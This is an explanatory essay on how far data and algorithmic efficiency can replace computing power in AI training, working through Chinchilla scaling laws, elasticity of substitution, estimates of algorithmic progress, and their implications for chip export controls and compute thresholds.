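# How far data and algorithms can replace computing power in AI, and what that means for controls on chips

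## The three inputs to AI and the attempts to control one of them

Developers build modern AI systems by training them, which means that a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, step by step, until the system performs well on examples. Training needs three technical inputs. Data are the examples. Algorithms are the design of the system and the method for adjusting its numbers. Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the arithmetic that chips carry out, or the chips themselves. Policy writers call these three inputs the "AI triad" and add a fourth, the skilled people who make the others work.

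Governments have tried to steer AI mainly through compute. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations, and later American and European rules single out AI models by the amount of compute used to train them. How well such policies work depends partly on whether developers with too few chips can compensate with more data or better algorithms.

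### One training run

In November 2026 the American company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an unusually full account of how it made a language model, a system that learns by predicting text. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact duplicates. After much more filtering, and with code and scientific documents added, it had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, the pieces of text (often a short word or part of one) that a model reads. Reflection trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The average piece of code was used 2.3 times.

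Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any one token. Its design, a "mixture of experts", divides most layers of the network into 256 blocks and sends each token through eight. This algorithmic choice has a large effect on how much compute the model needs.

The usual unit for that bill is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a simple rule gives the approximate total:

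training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per token for each parameter in use. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For Beam, the rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in under four weeks, so each chip averaged more than 220 trillion useful operations a second.

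By contrast, Meta's largest Llama 3 model is "dense", meaning that all 405 billion parameters are used for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the same rule implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3 used about eleven times as much compute as Beam, although it has fewer parameters in total and was trained on less text.

The figure for Beam covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Reflection then put the model through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This took 10,500 chips for four weeks, more chip time than pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts such a stage separately, adding the computing power used to generate the attempts to that used to learn from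 them. An estimate that only multiplies parameters by pretraining tokens leaves this stage out.

Outsiders often have to estimate training compute because developers rarely disclose it in full. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of disclosures. Developers gave the size of the training data in 37 cases but met the full requirement for training compute in only two. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a dozen small open models and puts Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half of Beam's pretraining compute, though Qwen3-8B has only a third as many active parameters.

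### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs divided by the percentage change in their relative price, with output held constant. For example, a restaurant can wash its dishes by machine or by hand. If machine time becomes 10% more expensive relative to wages, the owner will shift some of the washing to staff. If the ratio of machine hours to staff hours falls by 20%, σ is 2. If it falls by 5%, σ is 0.5.

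When σ is infinite, two inputs are perfect substitutes, meaning one can replace the other at a fixed rate, as with two brands of dishwasher tablet. When σ is zero, they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, where a spare left shoe adds nothing. When σ is 1, the ratio of the inputs changes by the same percentage as their relative price, so each input's share of the budget stays constant. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

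The table assumes that output depends equally on compute K and one other input L through the standard formula, output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. It shows how much of L a developer short of chips would need, as a multiple of the original amount, to keep output unchanged.

| σ | Compute falls by 10% | Compute falls by half | Compute falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
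| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

A mild shortage has much the same effect at every value of σ except zero, so a developer that copes well with 10% fewer chips has shown very little about how it would cope with 90% fewer. When σ is below 1, there is also a minimum level of compute below which no amount of the other input can restore the old output. The equal weights are only for illustration, and other weights would change that minimum.

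The value of σ for AI is not settled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it for research compute and researchers' labour, using data from four AI companies. One version of the calculation gave 2.58, which would mean that researchers could largely replace chips. Another, which measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, gave roughly zero.

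### Measuring efficiency in units of compute

Data can be counted in tokens and staff by headcount, but algorithmic improvements have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by how much compute they save. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this measure the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To calculate it, researchers train a model with compute C, apply the improvement and record the score. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the improved model performs like an unimproved one with five times the training compute.

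Reflection used nearly the same ratio to run its project. It tried each proposed change on a series of small models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and calculated how much compute its existing recipe would have needed to do as well. It treated differences under 5% as noise.

How far algorithms can replace computing power depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues discuss Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The extra training took about 0.1% as much compute as the original run. Toolformer then beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times the compute, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The extra training was therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in compute on those tests, but it didn't make the model 20 times better overall. For InstructGPT,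 which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute at following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests.

Comparing models by total parameter count overstates how much computing power a mixture of experts saves. A dense model with all of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters would have taken 21 times as much computing power to train on the same text, but it would also perform better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that the design gives about a twofold gain.

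Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In an early use of the idea, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute rose 300,000-fold, which implies that better methods supplied a further factor of 25. In the model used by *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), newer methods make a given number of parameters and tokens behave like a larger number of each, and these two larger numbers determine effective compute.

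Measuring progress with a single number hides the fact that some advances help more at larger scale, so developers with the fewest chips gain the least from them. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that halves the cost of training a tiny model and cuts the cost of training a huge one tenfold. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call such advances compute-dependent and note that some bring little benefit, or even harm, at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues accordingly treat the gain as a function of compute.

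### Why chips make a convenient handle

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for acting on compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by nineteen authors from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They first argue that compute is important, because the most capable general systems have tended to be the ones trained with the most compute. They then argue that governments can act on it in practice, because it has four properties that the other inputs lack or have to a lesser degree. Their qualitative scores are as follows.

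| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a mainstay of AI training when the report appeared, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A chip's owner can also keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one customer's work can't do another's at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed, but talent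 is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it.

A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compares this with nuclear trade, where each controlled product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Ownership of computing power has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

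Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that satellite images may reveal a data centre without showing what runs inside it, and that specialised systems can be dangerous even when they use little compute. They also concede that focusing on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses the most compute, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. They score a finished model low on detectability because someone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

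The objection most relevant to substitution is that computing power becomes a less effective means of controlling AI over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sastry and colleagues' admission that efficiency makes AI training "somewhat less governable" each year. It adds other ways around a limit on training compute, such as giving a model more computing time when it answers and building on existing models.

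### Export controls and thresholds

Export controls limit who can get chips. The US rules of October 2022, revised a year later, covered the chips most relevant to AI and the equipment and software China would need to make its own. They left out consumer products such as gaming chips, and at first they did not stop foreign customers from renting controlled chips over the internet. Such controls constrain everything a developer does with compute, including large training runs, experiments and serving users.

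Thresholds impose duties on training runs above a set size without restricting access to chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and nearly two months at the 21% of theoretical speed that Reflection achieved. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act also uses thresholds. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a small open model, calculates the model's training total as 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP by multiplying chip hours by measured speed at each stage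 of training. The developers needed this figure to classify the model under the European rules.

Substitution weakens the two policies in different ways. A threshold fails when a developer can reach a worrying level of ability with a training run below the line, so its usefulness depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest.

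Export controls usually aim at a country's position relative to its rivals, so a fall in the cost of developing AI is less decisive. A published algorithm also helps rivals with more chips. To catch up, a developer denied chips needs something that its rivals lack or have already used up, or that helps developers with few chips more than those with many. The candidates for replacing the missing computing power are more or better data, better algorithms, more researchers and the outputs of other developers' models.

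## Theory: what scaling laws say about trading one input for another

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text, from quantities such as its number of parameters and training tokens. Researchers train many small models, fit the formula to the results and use it to plan larger runs. They can also use it to find which combinations of inputs give equal loss, and so calculate how easily one input replaces another.

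### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the losses with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β control how fast the penalties shrink. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling an input cuts its penalty by 22%.

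The original fit was

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce it. They recovered the losses of 240 of the models from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and their fit was noticeably different:

loss = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original constants were wrong because their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer. Those constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio they used for their own large model.

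The law is named after that large model, Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and took about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed clearly better. By the corrected formula, Gopher's penalties were 0.05 for its size and 0.13 for its short training, or 0.18 in total, while Chinchilla's were about 0.08 each, or about 0.16 in total. Earlier researchers had advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase both by about the same factor, a little over three.

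### Parameters and tokens are complements

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, used the law to calculate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between parameters and tokens. The derivation is short if α and β are equal. One more parameter lowers the loss by αA/N^(1+α), and one more token lowers it by αB/D^(1+α). Dividing one by the other gives

(A/B) × (D/N)^(1+α)

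A developer that minimises its costs adjusts N and D until this ratio equals the price of a parameter relative to the price of a token. If that relative price rises by 1%, then (D/N)^(1+α) must also rise by 1%, so D/N rises by 1/(1+α) per cent. Therefore

σ = 1/(1+α)

Hao and Merrill used the average of the two original exponents, 0.312, and got a σ of 0.76. The corrected exponents give 0.74. Both values are below 1, so parameters and tokens are complements. When α and β are equal, the combinations of N and D that give the same loss follow the standard formula from the introduction, with ρ = −α. Reaching a given loss therefore takes a minimum amount of each input, which more of the other can't replace.

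This is not yet the elasticity between compute and data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer that adds tokens without shrinking its model also needs more compute. Unlike chips, parameters have no separate price.

### What happens when compute is the input

To bring compute into the law, replace N with C/(6D), where C is training compute:

loss = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^β

With C fixed, adding tokens lowers the data penalty but requires a smaller model, which raises the size penalty. The loss is lowest at the compute-optimal point, where these two effects cancel and αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, a few more tokens of the same quality make no difference to the loss, so they save no compute, and many more tokens make the loss worse.

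If α and β are equal, the two penalties are equal at this point, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is about 0.35.

Suppose that a developer starts at the compute-optimal point, with α = β = 0.35, and wants to keep the same loss with a different amount of data. Write d for the new number of tokens as a multiple of the old one, and n for the same multiple of parameters. The loss stays constant if

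n^(−0.35) + d^(−0.35) = 2

and the compute needed is n × d times the original. With half the data, d^(−0.35) is 1.275. That leaves 0.725 for the parameters, so n is 2.5 and the compute is 1.25 times the original. The table is an original calculation from the law, not a published result.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 0.28 times | 2.8 times |
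| Twice as many | 0.57 times | 1.15 times |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 10% fewer | 1.12 times | 1.004 times |
| Half | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| A quarter | 16 times | 4.1 times |
| A fifth | 57 times | 11 times |
| A sixth | 360 times | 60 times |
| An eighth | No number is enough | No amount is enough |

The limit is about one-seventh of the original data. Below that, the data penalty alone exceeds the two original penalties combined, so even an infinitely large model would do worse than the original.

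A little extra compute can therefore make up for a small shortage of data, but the compute needed rises rapidly as the shortage grows, until no amount is enough. A developer whose compute is cut, however, can't get back to its old loss by adding more of the same text. The best it can do is train a smaller model on fewer tokens. The part of the loss above E then rises by 13% if compute falls by half, and by 50% if compute falls by 90%. Extra text of the same quality doesn't reduce these increases, but better text might, because it can change the constants in the scaling law.

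Training on more data saves compute for a developer that was using too little data. The corrected fit implies that a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher with half the compute. But this gain comes from fixing a mistake, so developers that already split compute well between model size and data can't get it.

The same equations give an elasticity of substitution between compute and data of zero at the compute-optimal point, because no amount of extra data can make up for even a small loss of compute there. The elasticity is 0.44 when the developer has half the compute-optimal data, and it approaches 0.74 as data become scarcer. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, instead assume a constant elasticity of 0.83 in their model of the AI industry. They start from a scaling law with separate terms for compute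 and data, in which more data always helps. With equal weights on the two inputs, their formula implies that a developer could offset the loss of half its compute by using 2.2 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law, this is impossible because training on the extra tokens also uses compute.

### How much the numbers depend on the fit

The multiples in the table depend only on α and β, so they are the same for small and large runs. But researchers disagree about these exponents. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the original data points and gets a β of 0.44 or 0.46, depending on how it measures errors.

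The shape of the formula is also open to doubt. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 million to 778 million parameters and found that adding the two penalties left errors about three times larger than a different formula did. The better-fitting formula raises each penalty to the power of 3.75, adds the results and takes the 3.75th root, so the larger penalty dominates. They fitted it only to models of up to 271 million parameters, and it predicted the losses of the 778-million-parameter models to within 0.3%. For trading one input for another at constant loss, it is equivalent to a Chinchilla law with exponents of 0.42 and 0.47.

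The next table repeats the calculation with each set of exponents.

| Fit | Compute needed with half the data | With a quarter | With twice the data | Least data that can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.21 times | 3.2 times | 1.13 times | 12% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.26 times | 4.3 times | 1.15 times | 14% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, β = 0.46 | 1.31 times | 6.4 times | 1.17 times | 16% |
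| Huang and colleagues | 1.37 times | 15 times | 1.18 times | 20% |

The compute needed to make up for losing half the data barely varies, but making up for losing three-quarters takes anywhere from about 3 to 15 times the compute. The asymmetry appears in every row.

Many published scaling laws are a poor guide to trading one input for another. If every model in a study has the same number of tokens per parameter, the penalties for limited model size and limited data shrink together, and the fit can't separate them. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues devised a test for this problem in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), and 13 of the 24 published designs they checked failed it. The original Chinchilla experiments, which ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, passed.

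Predictions for much larger models are even less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. But on artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. An estimate of how much compute a rival would need for a much stronger model could be off by as much.

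The claim that no amount of compute is enough also needs qualifying, because the Chinchilla law assumes that a model reads each token once. Under that assumption, a developer with fixed data can use more compute only by enlarging the model. But a developer can also repeat the data, which moves the limit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a law that counts distinct examples separately from total examples seen and adds a penalty for overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns. This law predicted held-out results better than the older laws in 16 of 18 comparisons. It still implies a limit, because with finite data the best achievable loss gets worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited compute.

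### Small models trained for a long time

Most developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 models and found a median of 1,040 among dense models with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. Training a smaller model on more data costs more than necessary to reach a given performance, but the smaller model is cheaper to run each time someone uses it.

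The calculation is symmetrical because α and β are equal in the worked example. A model half the compute-optimal size therefore needs 2.5 times the tokens and 1.25 times the training compute to reach the same loss. The developer needs the extra training compute only once, while running the model afterwards takes half as much compute per token.

Qwen3-8B, with about 4,500 training tokens per parameter, is a more extreme case. If the corrected Chinchilla fit applied to it, a model with 38 billion parameters trained on 730 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with a tenth of the training compute. But that larger model would have needed nearly five times as much compute for each token processed in use. Counting training and use together, Qwen3-8B needs less compute once it has processed about 26 trillion tokens for users. These figures are only illustrative, because Qwen3-8B differs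 in design and training data from the models used to make the fit.

Experiments support training small models this way. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that very small models can match larger ones if they train on enough data, and that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. It also finds that the usual fitting procedure overestimates the benefit of extra data in such long runs. The extra compute used to train Qwen3-8B may therefore be more than tenfold.

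The case for small models becomes stronger if a developer lets the model try each problem many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. It gave every model the same amount of compute for answering, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. Across eight simple tasks, the best use of training compute shifted to much smaller models trained on far more tokens. The paper's measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it suits tasks such as programming, where a test can pick out the right answer. It is less informative about tasks where attempts are hard to check.

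More data of the same quality can therefore replace some of the compute used to run a model, although it can't replace the compute used to train it. A developer with few chips and many users may need less compute in total if it has plenty of text, but this doesn't help a developer that is struggling to train a leading model.

### The assumption inside effective compute

None of these laws has a separate term for algorithms. Researchers usually account for them with effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency times physical compute. Under this formula, better algorithms can make up for any loss of compute short of a total one. A developer that loses 90% of its compute can restore the old result with methods ten times as efficient, and one that loses 99.99% can do so with methods 10,000 times as efficient. In economic terms, the formula treats efficiency and compute as inputs with a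 σ of exactly 1. It also assumes that a given improvement saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size.

The Chinchilla law shows when that would be true. Suppose a new method makes each parameter as useful as v old ones and each token as useful as w old ones. The size penalty becomes A/(vN)^α and the data penalty B/(wD)^β. With compute C, the new method can then reach the same lowest loss as the old method with compute v × w × C. The gain is therefore v × w at every scale, as long as v and w are constant.

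If the method changes the exponents instead, the gain depends on scale. Suppose it raises both exponents from 0.35 to 0.40 and makes no difference in some small training run. In a run with 1,000 times as much compute, the method would be worth a 2.7-fold increase in compute, and with a million times as much, a 7.2-fold increase.

The compute an algorithm saves can also depend on the amount of data. Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, a design that feeds the model's final internal state for one token into its input for the next. They compared it with an ordinary model given enough compute to read its data twice. Latent feedback needed 8% more compute than the ordinary design at 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter, but it saved 15–18% at 100 and 44–48% at 400. These savings hold only if the model's size is fixed. By the fitted scaling law, a developer who can choose the size would do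 slightly better spending the same compute on a larger ordinary model. The same method could therefore count as nearly doubling effective compute or as slightly reducing it, depending on the amount of data and whether the model's size is fixed.

Economic models often ignore such differences. When Hao and Merrill compare their theory with real spending on AI training, they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year at every scale. This assumption is convenient for describing the industry as a whole, but it can't be used to tell whether a developer with few chips gains as much as one with many, because it already treats their gains as equal.

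### Do complements create overhangs?

Some people in AI safety argue informally that complements create "overhangs", stocks of one input that have little effect until more of another arrives and then cause a sudden jump in ability. On this view, if compute and algorithms are complements, restricting chips while research continues would store up progress until chips become available. People who make this argument start with perfect complements, where output = min(a, b), and cite the Chinchilla law as evidence that AI is close to that case.

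One written version wrongly represents a doubling in the productivity of input a as min(a/2, b) instead of min(2a, b). It then places the overhang in b, the input that was not improved. The overhang is actually in a, because if the two inputs were in balance before, b is now the bottleneck and half of a is surplus. The version's conclusion that the firm will use twice as much b is true only if the firm keeps all of its a and can get more b. A firm that wants the same output as before will use the same amount of b and half as much a.

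These slips don't defeat the basic idea, but the argument's threshold for overhangs, σ below 1, is also wrong. The table uses the equal-weights formula from the introduction and starts with an output of 1. Algorithms first improve tenfold while compute stays the same, and then compute also rises tenfold.

| σ | Output after algorithms improve | Output after compute rises too | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
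| Infinite | 5.5 | 10 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | 10 | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |

The jump grows steadily as σ falls, with no threshold at 1. For every finite σ, including the σ of 1 in the effective-compute formula, better algorithms increase the output that the new chips add. If the inputs are perfect substitutes (infinite σ), the tenfold rise in compute adds 4.5 units of output whether or not the algorithms have improved. The lower σ is, the more of the gain from better algorithms appears only after the chips arrive.

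The Chinchilla law gives an idea of the size of the data overhang. Suppose that a developer at the compute-optimal point, with both exponents at 0.35, receives 100 times as much compute. With unlimited text, its loss above E falls by 55%. If it has no new text and trains on what it has only once, that loss falls by 40%, the same as it would with 19 times the compute and unlimited text. Having the extra text in store is therefore worth about a fivefold increase in compute. This overhang is real but far smaller than it would be if the inputs were perfect complements, because then the developer would gain nothing from more compute without new text.

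Hao and Merrill's theory shows why improving one input needn't increase the use of another. They simplify the Chinchilla law by treating its inputs as perfect complements, and consider a firm that has run out of new data. If the firm learns to get more from each token, its most profitable model becomes larger and it uses more compute, as the overhang argument predicts. But if chips become cheaper, the firm trains the same model and spends less, because it has no more data to use with extra compute.

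The argument is weakest where it extends a result about data to algorithms. The Chinchilla law describes how parameters and tokens combine under one training method, not how research and compute combine to produce better methods. Its elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.75 therefore can't show that restricting chips would create an overhang of algorithms.

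## Statistics from released models: how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

The faster methods improve, the sooner they can make up for a developer's missing chips. Researchers estimate the rate of improvement from the training compute, release dates and test scores of existing models.

Studies of released models estimate this decline in two ways. The least-compute method tracks the smallest training run that has reached a chosen score so far. If that record falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in a year, efficiency has risen tenfold. This method requires few assumptions, but only a handful of models set records at any one score, so one unusual model can change the estimate a lot.

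The fitted-model method uses all the models, including those that set no record. Researchers write an equation that relates performance to compute and release date, and find the constants that best match the data. The constants show how much extra compute would improve performance as much as a year of progress does. This method makes better use of scarce data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

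### The early estimates

Hernandez and Brown applied the least-compute method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could reach that accuracy with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had therefore halved every 16 months, or fallen about 1.7-fold a year.

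The result depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training pictures, and stopping it there would have cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The method also misses progress that makes an ability possible for the first time. AlexNet was itself a large advance, but the method can't count it because no earlier system had reached the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought 44-fold was probably too low.

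Erdil and Besiroglu later applied the fitted-model method to image recognition in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They found that the compute needed for a given ability halved every 9 months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the halving time as 4 to 25 months, which includes the older estimate.

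For language, Ho and colleagues fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

loss = A/(N × e^(pY))^α + B/(D × e^(qY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Their sum is the growth rate of compute efficiency. Based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given loss is estimated to have halved every 8.4 months, or fallen 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

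This study is the source of the often-repeated figure that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, which is an extrapolation. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, the gain over nine years is only about 7,400-fold. A 22,000-fold gain requires halving every 7.5 months. The ends of the confidence interval give nine-year gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and in later experiments, most of a gain of this size came from two changes that help more at larger scale. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the period, and Ho and colleagues credit that growth with 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

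### Recent estimates

Loss on old text collections says little about what current models can do, and individual tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability scale. They then used the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

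Small errors in k greatly change the estimated yearly gain, because the calculation divides by k and then takes an exponential. Llama 2 alone, with a k of 0.20, gives a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives a 20-fold gain. Other analyses of nearly the same data also gave quite different answers.

| Calculation | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama generations | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
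| k from all models, ignoring release dates | 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Compute and release date fitted together | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Least-compute method | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

The least-compute method can produce absurd results over short periods. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute needs fell fivefold every month, they would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

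*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from a more practical measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long people need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Within two model families, ten times the compute made the length about 2.8 times greater. At that rate, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Physical training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for better methods, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. The estimate relies on only two model families, but it includes improvements in training after pretraining, which the 2024 study left out.

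The highest serious estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher applied the least-compute method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed for a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. *The Closing Window* cites this estimate as the top of its range.

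Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls, from frontier progress, which is how much the best models improve through better methods. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. It is also the more relevant rate for a developer short of chips. But results for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and critics in the comments objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. Newer models also tend to use more compute when answering, which is not included in training compute. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

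Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone*, reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. As a check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and does much better on a test of general knowledge. The comparison implies a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Tenfold a year would mean a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs are not that different, which is one reason Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

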